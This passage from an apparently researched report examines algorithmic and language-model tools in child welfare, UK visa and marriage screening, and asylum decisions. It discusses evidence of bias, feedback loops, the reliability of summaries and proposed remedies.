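Staff at the Dutch student grants agency also made the final choice, but they increased the disparity, using instructions that partly repeated factors already included in the score. Screeners in Allegheny had the caller's account and could ask whether an old record still mattered. Discretion seems most useful when staff have relevant information that the model lacks.

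It also requires them to keep thinking, and McQuillan fears they will stop. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to see how they treated scores. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention only to very high or low ones, and even then they seldom changed a decision to match. They complained that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, though they did not object to it on principle. When a technical fault in Allegheny produced some wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendations in those cases. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so this was not a severe test.

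When staff ignore a score, they avoid deferring to it blindly, but they also lose a check on their own prejudices. This may be why the racial gap in Allegheny fell most where the rules made the score harder to ignore. Requiring an investigation unless a supervisor overrules it gives screeners less freedom to treat similar families differently, while still allowing exceptions for unusual cases. It also sends investigators to more families who did nothing to justify a visit. Among the highest-scoring reports, the share that led to an investigation without a removal rose for both Black and white families. Some of these families may have received useful help, but others will have gone through a frightening inquiry needlessly.

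Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) defends the tool by arguing that it would be ethically questionable not to use the most accurate prediction available. This is a serious argument when a missed case can lead to a child's death. But the ACLU's retrained models show that almost equally accurate versions can treat families with old jail or probation records quite differently. The county therefore can't choose between them on accuracy alone and still has to decide which records it is fair to use.

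### Detecting discrimination and correcting it

Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A person may hide a prejudice or be unaware of it, but an investigator can inspect an algorithm's training data and the outcome it predicts, then change one fact about a person and rerun the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues said this depends on rules that require agencies to keep the necessary records and open them to examination.

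The Allegheny evidence supports the claim that bias is easier to detect in an algorithm than in human decisions. The ACLU could remove the jail and probation records from the tool and see what changed, whereas screeners cannot redo ten years of decisions as if they had not known which parents had been in jail. Rittenhouse and colleagues also used the tool to score reports from before 2016, and found that screeners had treated Black and white families with equal scores differently. An agency could check its staff this way without ever showing them the scores. The check would be imperfect, because a score that overstates the risk in Black families would hide some of the human bias against them.

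Dedyaev tracked six features of the tool's institutional set-up, including appeals and who bears the consequences of errors. Nine years of evaluations, an academic audit, national press coverage and federal scrutiny changed none of them, and families still had no way to appeal against a score. These findings rest on Dedyaev's coding alone, and the county did respond in part by updating the model and its thresholds several times. Dedyaev also credits the human decision at the start of the process with preventing a drift towards harsher control.

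In 2026, the county's website still described the tool as part of its screening. By contrast, Oregon stopped using its own child welfare algorithm after concerns about the effect on Black families, and California abandoned plans for one, partly for similar reasons.

### An unpublished audit in Latin America

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a national model in Latin America that gives risk scores to 3.9 million children, making it a much larger system than Allegheny's. Auditors found problems in it six years before the public learned of them in July 2026. The model is meant to find children whose rights are at risk and who need support. It uses 280 variables from seven public sources to produce a monthly list of children for local offices in pilot areas to prioritise, whereas Allegheny scores a family only after somebody reports it.

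As in Allegheny, the model predicts an official intervention rather than harm itself. The developers tried five possible outcomes and chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, sometimes because the programmes are full or the agency never hears of them.

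The developers reported an accuracy of 0.94 on the same ranking measure the ACLU used, compared with Allegheny's 0.739. But only about 3 in 1,000 children are separated from their families, so most alerts concern children who will not be. Among 100,000 children, 300 will be separated. The system suggests an alert for the 5 per cent with the highest scores, or 5,000 children. It detects 73 per cent of the separations, finding 219 and missing 81. The other 4,781 alerts, or 96 per cent, are for children who will not be separated. These may not be harmful mistakes if an alert leads to help the family wants, but a caseworker who hears "94 per cent accurate" would probably expect far fewer of them.

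The developers excluded two groups from the screening model's training data, children aged 16 and 17 and children without information about their parents, but the system still scored them. It used 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. Children whose relatives had been involved with the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.

Predicted risk rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and the auditors call the model a poverty detector. Poverty is strongly linked to maltreatment, so this pattern alone does not prove that the predictions were wrong. A more troubling result is that children with citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction, perhaps because many migrant children have no national identity number and leave few records. Eubanks worries about families whom the state monitors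 too closely, but when a system is meant to offer support, children with few records can also miss out on help.

The auditors recommended telling caseworkers what the model really predicts and how many children it misses. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone acted on it, and they assume the system is still scoring children. Their confidentiality agreement prevents them from naming the country.

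## Visa sorting and immigration enforcement

The Dutch tax authority broke the law when it treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, but immigration officials can often do so lawfully. Britain requires visas from citizens of only some countries. Its Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race but makes exceptions for immigration control. Under one exception, a minister can authorise officials to examine applications from particular nationalities more rigorously. David Neal, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, explains in *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023) that the exceptions for race cover nationality and ethnic or national origin, but not colour.

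### How the Home Office graded visa applicants

In 2015, the Home Office, the British interior ministry, began grading visa applications with what it called a streaming tool, which it expected to cut costs and make decisions more secure. It received about 2.9 million applications a year and reduced the number of centres deciding them from 110 in 2006 to 21 in 2016. Neal's predecessor, David Bolt, warned in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) that fewer officials would have first-hand experience of the countries people applied from.

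The software worked through a series of yes/no questions about each application and rated it green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. Staff updated the questions using feedback from colleagues and data on known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions. This process is consistent with what Seema Malhotra, a minister, told Parliament in *Visas* (2024), that the tool had not used AI.

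Government lawyers confirmed in 2020 that nationality was one of the factors used by the Home Office's visa streaming tool. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office also had a list of "suspect" nationalities whose applications were automatically rated red, and nationality could count against other applicants when combined with other facts. The BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* attributes the claim about automatic red ratings to campaigners.

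The colour determined how much time an official had for each decision. The table gives Bolt's figures for visit visas at the Croydon centre and an estimate of the time per decision, which assumes a working day of just over seven hours.

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions expected from one official per day | 75 | 35 | 25 |
| Approximate time per decision | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 17 minutes |
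| Applications, January–February 2017 | 13,560 | 3,662 | 6,421 |
| Refused | 3.6% | 18.9% | 51.4% |

Officials might also verify an amber or red applicant's documents or phone their employer. An official who wanted to approve a red application had to justify the decision to a more senior colleague.

The refusal rates do not show that the colours changed anyone's decision, because a tool that was good at spotting weak applications would produce the same pattern. Bolt was nonetheless worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Managers had to review red applications that were approved and green ones that were refused, but not decisions that matched the colour. When his inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to cite the colour to defend them.

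Officials often went against the tool's rating, approving nearly half of the red visit applications. In applications to settle in Britain, they approved a larger share of reds (72 per cent) than of ambers (62.5 per cent). They were expected to decide only 12 settlement applications a day, so they may have had time to consider more than the rating. But settlement cases also differ from visit cases in other ways, and nobody tested how officials would have decided the same applications without seeing a rating.

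### How one refusal could lead to another

The Home Office placed nationalities on its list partly because of "adverse events". These included overstaying and unauthorised work, but also visa refusals.

The danger is that a nationality can stay on the list because of refusals that the list itself caused. Suppose, for example, that a nationality joins the list if officials refuse more than 150 of every 1,000 applications. Applicants from two countries are equally honest, and officials refuse 100 per 1,000 from each under ordinary scrutiny, or 200 per 1,000 when applications are rated red. One year, a forgery ring pushes refusals for the first country up to 160 per 1,000, and it joins the list. The police break up the ring, but officials now refuse 200 per 1,000 because the applications are rated red, so the first country stays on the list while the second never joins it.

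The extra refusals may be correct, since officials who look harder may find real forgeries. But similar forgeries from the second country would go unrecorded, as with unequal checks on benefit claims.

In June 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful (Sam Trendall, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). They argued that it discriminated by race and that the feedback loop made its results irrational. They also argued that the minister had authorised only closer examination of applicants of certain nationalities, but that the ratings influenced the decisions themselves.

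The Home Office denied the allegations but suspended the tool that August, before any hearing, and promised a redesign. In EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*, JCWI's legal policy director, Chai Patel, calls this Britain's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system. The challenge got rid of the tool, but no judge decided whether it was unlawful. The Home Office did not reveal the list of nationalities or how much each factor counted. Without the list, outsiders cannot check Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people", which the Home Office rejected.

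### The return of the nationality list

For a while, staff sorted visit applications by hand without considering nationality. An application counted as simple if the applicant met at least three of four conditions:

- They had recently travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in one of certain other European countries.
- The trip would cost them no more than a tenth of their annual income.
- They or their sponsor had been in work for two years.
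- They planned to stay for less than a month.

Junior officials handled simple applications, and more senior ones handled the rest, which the Home Office called complex.

Facts like these can still act as proxies for nationality. Suppose a Ghanaian nurse earns £6,000 a year, has had her job for five years and wants to make a £900 trip to Britain. The trip would cost 15 per cent of her income and she has never been to Europe, so she meets only two conditions and her application counts as complex. A British-based nurse on £30,000 could spend £3,000 on a trip and still meet the condition on cost. If the Ghanaian nurse had visited Britain three years earlier, her application would have counted as simple. But she would have needed a visa for that visit, so one refusal can make the next application harder even if no one looks at nationality.

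In October 2021, the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, under a new ministerial authorisation. The next month it introduced software called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which compares applications with "risk profiles" as well as conditions like those above. At the end of 2022, 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, made an application complex. Each combined nationality with another factor, such as where the person applied.

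Neal's inspectors thought one of these profiles too broad. It covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular type of location, because about 6 per cent of applicants who matched it had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile did not tell officials to check anything in particular, and the inspectors struggled to see how it would reduce the risk. The Home Office replied that a more senior official's attention was itself extra scrutiny.

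This attention slows decisions. Of the visit applications received on one day in November 2022, officials decided 92 per cent of the simple ones within 15 working days, but only 50 per cent of the complex ones.

A nationality could join the new list because of how many of its citizens claimed asylum in Britain or how often officials refused them for offences such as using false documents. Claiming asylum is lawful, so the first criterion can count against visitors from a country simply because other people are fleeing it. The second is narrower than counting every refusal, but it still depends on how closely officials check. In one week, extra checks at Croydon uncovered 80 to 100 forgeries in applications CARS had selected. This is good evidence that the checks catch fraud, but they could also keep a nationality on the list.

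Neal concluded that CARS appeared to comply with equality law, although some reviews of the profiles were long overdue and five of the ten equality assessments his inspectors sampled cited Wikipedia for statistics. He found little sign that the software dictated decisions. Inspectors were completely satisfied that it had not influenced the decisions on 81 of 100 sampled applications. In the other 19, officials wrote that they had taken the result into account, but staff said this was standard wording. One junior official told inspectors, "We look at the case and don't trust the CARS". Junior officials can approve an application, or pass it to a senior colleague if they think it is more complex than the software suggests.

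Some of the most troubling practices took place outside the software. At one centre, staff had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, although national policy did not require this and inspectors could not establish a legal basis for it. A digital notebook contained other informal warnings. Some entries concerned protected characteristics, and nobody had assessed their effect on equality. The Home Office responded that it had already carried out four of Neal's five recommendations, including one to stop practices that broke its own policy.

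The Home Office has since applied the same approach to other visas. UK Visas and Immigration's *Complexity application routing solution (family)* (2025) covers marriage and family applications. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution*, which covers student visas, describes the method as "basic algorithms" rather than machine learning, and justifies any indirect effect on protected groups as necessary to protect the immigration system.

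### Predicting sham marriages

The Home Office uses machine learning to look for sham marriages, which couples enter to get around immigration rules. It first automated this work in March 2015, then in April 2019 switched to a machine learning model trained on three years of past referrals, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021).

Registrars must refer a couple to the Home Office if either partner is a foreign national without a secure immigration status. The model sorts couples into "pass" and "fail" using the information they gave and any report from the registrar about suspicious behaviour. Those who fail may face interviews and home visits, and cannot marry if they refuse to cooperate. If officials decide the relationship is a sham, the couple can still marry, but one or both may be removed from the country.

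The model has eight criteria. The Home Office has disclosed two, the number of journeys the couple have made together and the difference in their ages, as the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) records. Many shared journeys seem a reasonable sign of a stronger relationship, but a couple will find it harder to make them if they are poor or if one of them cannot safely leave and re-enter Britain.

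Officials say that the hidden criteria do not use protected characteristics such as nationality, but the results differ by nationality. Public Law Project's *Written evidence (NTL0046)* describes a Home Office graph showing that the model failed between 20 and 25 per cent of Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian couples, a higher rate than for any other nationality. To show how often the model wrongly failed genuine couples of each nationality, the Home Office would have to publish what its investigations found, and ideally investigate some couples who passed.

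The Home Office used the model to reduce the "explicit discrimination" that fixed rules can introduce. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the model had learned from outcomes under the earlier system, so it might have replaced open discrimination with a hidden kind. The First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023) sets out this argument, which is close to Benjamin's warning about attempts to fix bias. Researchers could investigate it by comparing England and Wales with Scotland and Northern Ireland, where staff apply the same risk factors by hand. If the gaps between nationalities were equally large there, the factors would be a more likely cause than the software.

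Public Law Project went to the tribunal to get the other six criteria. The Home Office argued that criminal gangs, which coerce vulnerable people into sham marriages, would use them to coach couples on how to pass. The First-tier Tribunal accepted this and also accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination". But it thought that publishing the criteria would not help people understand the discrimination, because the registrars' referrals could have a similar effect. The Upper Tribunal dismissed an appeal in February 2024.

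Both tribunals were deciding a freedom of information dispute, so neither ruled on whether the Home Office could justify the disadvantage to some nationalities, which would determine whether that disadvantage was lawful. Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* announced in February 2023 that the charity had taken the first step towards a separate case on that question. The charity also suspected, though this has not been established, that officials did not review every "fail", contrary to Home Office policy.

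### Recommending people for enforcement

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends people already in Britain for immigration decisions or enforcement. *Automating the hostile environment* explains that Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making information requests before it received details of the tool. The data regulator, the ICO, allowed the government to withhold parts of the documents to protect immigration controls. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that the tool covered about 41,000 people facing removal action. The government says IPIC makes the work more efficient by helping caseworkers decide what to do first.

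Critics fear that caseworkers will simply approve the recommendations. In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool used to review migrants' electronic tagging. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, it alleges that human review is inadequate and that migrants do not know enough about the tools to challenge them. To test the first allegation, the regulator could check how often caseworkers reject a recommendation and whether rejecting one takes more work than accepting it.

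### When a nationality rule becomes racializing surveillance

Browne's term "racializing surveillance" fits visa checks better when officials treat nationality as evidence that a person is dishonest, and when the nationalities they suspect follow a racial boundary. Checking a passport is not enough by itself, because a visa system cannot work unless officials know people's nationality. The streaming tool clearly met the first condition, but whether it met the second depends on which nationalities were on the secret list.

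The rule on first-time travellers from Africa is the clearest example. Africa has more than fifty countries, and their different rates of overstaying, asylum claims and forged documents do not easily explain a rule for the whole continent. The rule comes much closer to using a racial category than a list of particular countries would, although it does not mention colour.

The marriage model is harder to fit into Browne's history of the surveillance of Black people, since the four nationalities it failed most often are European. Her definition allows for racial boundaries that change with time and place, and suspicion of eastern and southern Europeans is arguably such a boundary. But the figures could also reflect real differences between nationalities in how often people enter sham marriages, and the published evidence is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

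Officials can discriminate by nationality without software. In 2022, Neal raised concerns in *An inspection of juxtaposed controls* that staff at British border checks across the Channel might be discriminating against certain nationalities, directly or indirectly.

The streaming tool made such distinctions harder for an individual official to ignore. An official who thought a nationality's reputation was undeserved still received the application marked red and had to defend an approval to a superior. If an official thought a green application deserved a closer look, there were about six minutes in which to do it. The tool also stored the results in a form that could influence the next year's ratings more systematically than an official's private prejudice could.

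However, formal profiles are easier to inspect than office habits. Neal's team could ask for every CARS profile and check its date, supporting data and equality assessment, but they learned of the rule about Africa only when they visited the office that used it.

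## Language models that read social care and asylum files

A summary written by a language model is harder to audit than a visa profile or a risk score, because it contains no number to compare between groups and no list of factors that count against a person. Any bias would be in which details the summary includes and how it describes them.

Suppose a social worker notes that an 84-year-old has fallen twice, cannot wash without help, enjoys the radio and sees her son on Sundays. One summary might mention the falls and the washing, and another the radio and the son. Both would be accurate, but an official deciding whose care to arrange first would probably respond faster to the summary that mentions the falls. Researchers call it inclusion bias when summaries leave out different facts for different groups, and linguistic bias when they use different words for the same facts depending on the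 group. Checking one summary against its file may reveal an omission, but it cannot show whether the model omits such facts more often for women than for men.

### Care records with the gender changed

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for both kinds of bias with real records from a London local authority. Social workers had written a short portrait of each older person's needs. Rickman used a language model to make a second version that changed only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". The study excluded portraits that mentioned domestic violence and those that would not make sense after the change, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. This left 617 pairs.

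Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's BART and Google's T5 dated from 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma from 2024. Rickman judged the summaries by counterfactual fairness, which requires a system to treat a person as it would if only their gender were different.

The study measured how positive or negative the summaries sounded, how often they used words related to themes such as physical health, and how often they used each word. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. BART and T5 showed some differences, and Gemma showed the most.

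| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a tendency to begin women's summaries with the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and men's with the person. In one pair of summaries, the man's described "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman's described her as independent and able to maintain her personal care "despite her limitations". In another, the man's summary named delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

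Gemma's summaries rarely contained invented information. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any of the four models added a diagnosis that was not in the notes. A reviewer who checked only for false statements would therefore have missed almost all of the problem.

Because care depends on need, a more negative summary may get someone more help. Gemma's summaries of men sounded more negative than those of women, so a standard bias test could have wrongly suggested bias against men.

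The average differences were fairly small. Men's summaries contained about 5 per cent more physical health terms and 8 per cent more mental health terms, so the most striking pairs are not typical. The study did not test whether officials who read the summaries would give women less care, and a later home visit might correct a misleading first impression. The study covered only short notes from one authority, and tested gender but not ethnicity. Llama 3 had prepared the notes it later summarised, which may have given it a slight advantage.

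All four models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to models an agency might buy in late 2026. The difference between Gemma and Llama 3 is more useful because it shows that two models from the same year can treat the same files differently. Results also may not carry over between tasks. Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia.

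*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports a later test of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Researchers swapped the patient's gender in 50 heart patients' notes and asked the model for possible diagnoses. They also had GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 invent thousands of patients across 15 heart conditions, and GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of them. Diagnosis is a different task from summarising a care record, so an agency would still need to test its own model on its own files. Rickman has published code for this.

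### Turning Toronto case notes into a score

Language models can also read case notes and produce a risk score. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, tried this with 37,201 notes from the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, a child welfare agency. The notes were written between 2022 and 2025 and cover 583 families.

Each family had a plan with goals to meet before the agency would close the case. The researchers had a small version of Llama 3.1 summarise each note and then label whether the summary showed progress towards a goal. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that showed no progress. For example, a family with 60 notes, 27 of which showed no progress, would score 0.45.

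The Allegheny score predicts whether a court will remove a child, but this score depends entirely on what staff wrote. A note about an unanswered phone call would presumably count as no progress, so a family whose social worker recorded every call could score higher than a similar family whose worker did not. Earlier research compared the model's labels with human labels on 6,031 notes, which tested how well the model reads notes but not whether a lack of recorded progress means that a child is in danger.

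The 178 families served by Inner Toronto teams had an average score of 0.443, compared with 0.385 for the 405 families served by Outer Toronto teams. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Moon and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of social and economic differences between parts of the city. Different note-taking habits could also have contributed.

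These averages come from real case notes, but the results on scarcity come from a simulation. The researchers ranked the families by score and calculated who would receive extra support if the agency had places for only some of them. They did not observe the agency using the scores to decide who got help.

| Share of families who get a place | Inner Toronto families chosen | Outer Toronto families chosen | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
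|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 1.03 | 3.1 |
| 45% | 49.7% | 42.9% | 1.16 | 6.8 |
| 25% | 32.6% | 21.5% | 1.52 | 11.1 |
| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 2.84 | 5.9 |

With places for almost everyone, the difference in average scores hardly mattered. With places for one family in twenty, Inner Toronto families were nearly three times as likely to get one. Moon and colleagues derive a formula for this pattern. When places are very scarce, the ratio between the groups' chances grows roughly in proportion to

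exp(*t* × *ρ* × Δ)

where *t* is the score needed to get a place, *ρ* is how closely the score follows the real risk, and Δ is the difference between the groups' average risks.

Suppose risk in two groups follows bell curves of equal width, with one centred half a standard deviation higher. If the cut-off is at the lower group's average, 69 per cent of the higher group and 50 per cent of the lower group qualify, a ratio of 1.4. If the cut-off is two standard deviations higher, 6.7 and 2.3 per cent qualify, a ratio of 2.9. Now suppose the score follows real risk only half as closely, with random error making up the difference. The ratio at the higher cut-off falls to 1.8, because random error makes the two groups' chances of qualifying more equal.

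Moon and colleagues call this the accuracy trap. When they added random error to the Toronto scores, the ratio between the two areas shrank.

The table also shows that the ratio is largest when 5 per cent of families get a place, while the gap in percentage points is larger when 25 per cent do. Moon and colleagues prefer the ratio because every group's chances are small when places are scarce, so differences in percentage points can look trivial. The 5 per cent result is uncertain because it depends on only about 29 families.

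A wide gap isn't necessarily unfair. If Inner Toronto families really need more support, the ranking is meant to give them more. Moon and colleagues ran the same simulation on US breast cancer records, in which Black patients had a higher predicted risk of death than white patients. If there were places for 5 per cent of patients, Black patients would have been about twice as likely as white patients to get one. That seems reasonable if a place means faster treatment, but the same gap would be much more troubling if the ranking were used to choose whom to investigate.

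For agencies that find the gap unacceptable, Moon and colleagues suggest putting everyone above a certain score in one band and drawing lots. This would spread places more evenly, but some would go to families with less need.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The transcript of a British asylum interview can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes trials of two tools built on language models. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript, and Asylum Policy Search (APS) finds and summarises official information about the claimant's country.

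The 2024 summarisation trial compared 334 cases in which officials used the tool with 95 in which they did not. Officials who used it spent 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts, a saving of 32 per cent. In a separate trial, the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Reviewers found that a similar share of sampled decisions met quality standards with and without the tools.

However, technical specialists checked all the interview summaries before any official saw them, and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore showed how officials work with checked summaries, but not what happens when they receive a faulty one.

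Even so, about six of the 26 officials who answered the survey (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries. Some officials complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out references to keep the trial technically simple, but this made the summaries harder to check.

The trial was too small to test whether outcomes varied for every group of claimants. The Home Office found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but could not rule one out for groups such as women or people of less common nationalities. It looked for over-reliance on the tool by interviewing 11 officials, none of whom thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, since officials may not notice when a summary omits a fact.

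A woman might say early in her asylum interview that police arrested her in March, then forty pages later in the transcript correct this to May and explain that she had confused two arrests. A summary that gave both dates but omitted the explanation would make her seem inconsistent, which could damage her credibility. An official who reread the whole transcript would find the explanation, but officials trying to save time might not reread all of it.

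Rickman's method would be harder to apply to asylum cases. A claimant's nationality, religion or gender may be the reason she is in danger, so changing it would change the claim. People could instead list the important facts in a sample of transcripts and count how many the summaries omit for each group.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025 and the summarisation tool to all caseworkers in April 2026, and that both tools use GPT-4o. Open Rights Group is a digital rights organisation that opposes the use of AI in immigration decisions, but it obtained much of its evidence from ministers and freedom of information requests.

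The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists later checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, about 0.3 per cent of the estimated number of cases. Of these, 22 per cent failed an initial assessment, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed.

If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate at the first stage was probably between 17 and 28 per cent. That range is well above the 9 per cent in the trial, but Open Rights Group could not establish what counted as a failure, so the specialists may have applied a stricter standard. More worryingly, specialists checked every summary in the trial but hardly any afterwards. The search tool gets even less scrutiny. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of it had stopped.

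Open Rights Group also found that the number of initial asylum decisions per month had fallen by about 42 per cent since April 2026, compared with the same period a year earlier. The minutes saved in the trial had therefore not produced a visible rise in decisions. The fall does not show that the tools slowed anyone down, because staffing and the mix of cases may also have changed.

Claimants are not told that officials use the tools. Claimants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary (Illingworth, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, 2026). Johari (2026) objects that the summarisation tool reconstructs a claimant's account without marking where it departs from the original. The campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned the *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). It concludes that the Home Office's use of the tools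 is probably unlawful, partly because claimants may be unable to correct inaccurate personal data, though a court might disagree.

The Home Office replies that people still make the decisions. In *Asylum* (2026), a minister's answer to Parliament, Norris describes the summarisation tool as an aid that officials cannot use to decide a claim. This is a good answer to the fear that software will refuse people asylum by itself, but it does not address what a summary leaves out. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the borders inspector, a post Neal once held, was considering an investigation.

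### Would more capable AI do less harm?

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that automation has been harsh on marginalised groups partly because software that follows narrow rules cannot recognise special circumstances. A more general system could consider much more of a person's situation, and its designers could guide it to look for unusual cases and facts that agencies have historically neglected.

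Their main example is that US tax audits fell more often on Black taxpayers. They argue that the tax authority's software concentrated on low-paid workers because their returns were simple enough for it to handle. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could ignore trivial discrepancies in those returns and also examine the complicated finances of the rich. They define AGI as AI that matches or beats 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

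The argument is persuasive where an agency makes mistakes because reading each file properly costs too much. A capable system could have compared a Robodebt claimant's payslips with her benefit record and found that she had earned nothing while claiming. It could also have shown a Dutch parent which signature was missing.

But the Australian department could have demanded the payslips itself and chose not to, and Dutch officials often knew which document was missing but refused to say. Better software does not help much when an agency has little interest in the answer, and it does not correct a badly chosen goal, as the tax audit simulations showed.

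The evidence from 2026 is mixed and mostly indirect. The asylum tool reads detailed personal accounts, the kind of context that Bullock and colleagues say older software lacked, yet more than a fifth of the sampled summaries failed. This suggests that a model that can read context may not reliably pass it on. The result is weaker evidence about the best current models, since GPT-4o is more than two years old.

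The Toronto simulation challenges the argument differently, suggesting that a more accurate score can widen the relative gap between groups when help is scarce, even if the score is unbiased. However, Moon and colleagues added random error to one score rather than comparing a weaker model with a stronger one. Bullock and colleagues could also reply that identifying who most needs help is what a capable system should do.

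A more direct test would be to give the same files to caseworkers, older rule-based software and a current model. Each file would contain a circumstance that should change the decision, such as a job that ended halfway through the year. Researchers could then count how often each of the three identified it, and check whether the results differed by ethnicity, disability or gender.

Bullock and colleagues also have serious worries, including that cheap monitoring could lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes minor breaches that officials once let pass. They give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Regulators could see this and had Tesla recall the software, although police often overlook the same habit in people. Perfect enforcement would probably be hardest on people who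 depend on benefits or visas, because they have the most rules to follow and the most to lose from a small mistake.

They also doubt that existing forms of accountability would work. Nobody can punish an AI system as they would an official, and if many agencies rely on the same model, one fault could harm people across all of them.

Centralised control may be the most important concern Bullock and colleagues raise. If AI replaces the officials who might question an instruction, a danger Schmitz and Bryson also raised, a few people could direct all of the work. Bullock and colleagues consider this incompatible with a free society unless governments deliberately build in ways for others to influence and check the system.

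The asylum tool already allows a milder form of central control, because one change to the language model's instructions could affect every summary. If the Home Office told the model to emphasise inconsistencies, for example, claimants throughout the system might look less credible. There is no evidence that the Home Office has done this, but it has refused to publish the instructions, so outsiders cannot check.

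## Proposed remedies: abolition, regulation and public participation

The Home Office could answer many criticisms of its asylum tools by checking more summaries, publishing its instructions to the language model and telling claimants what it is doing. Benjamin, Browne and McQuillan want changes that an agency is less likely to make on its own. They expect the people affected by the systems to do much of the work, which leaves open who would decide benefit claims in the meantime.

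### Abolitionist tools and watching back

The subtitle of Benjamin's book is *Abolitionist Tools for the New Jim Code*. She uses "abolitionist tools" to mean technology, research and organising that help to free people instead of managing them more efficiently. One example is Appolition, an app that rounded up users' purchases and put the spare change towards bail. She contrasts it with Promise, a company that also gets people out of jail but whose app lets the authorities keep track of them after their release.

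Programmers and community groups can build such tools without waiting for a government. During Robodebt, for instance, a simple calculator that worked out entitlement fortnight by fortnight would have shown the woman who lost her job that she owed nothing. She would still have needed the department to cancel the debt and pay her next benefit.

Browne's dark sousveillance has a longer history, from enslaved people who forged passes and sang songs that warned of slave patrols to people who film the police today. Evasion suits someone avoiding a patrol or a camera better than someone claiming a benefit, because an agency pays only people who give it their details. A claimant who hides her address may lose the money or be accused of fraud.

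Monitoring the agencies that monitor claimants has worked better. For example, lawyers' figures on their clients led the Dutch student grant agency to drop its risk profile. Like Benjamin's tools, this scrutiny can expose a bad system but not replace it, so claimants must still deal with the existing office until somebody changes it.

### Decomputing and people's councils

McQuillan wants to change the office itself through decomputing, which he defines as less large-scale computation, more say for affected people, and leaving matters of judgement to people. Western University's (2026) summary of a talk he gave adds degrowth, "deautomatisation" and "care without categorisations". *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, in Scottish Left Review, explains that degrowth in this sense means reorganising economic activity around social needs rather than simply shrinking it.

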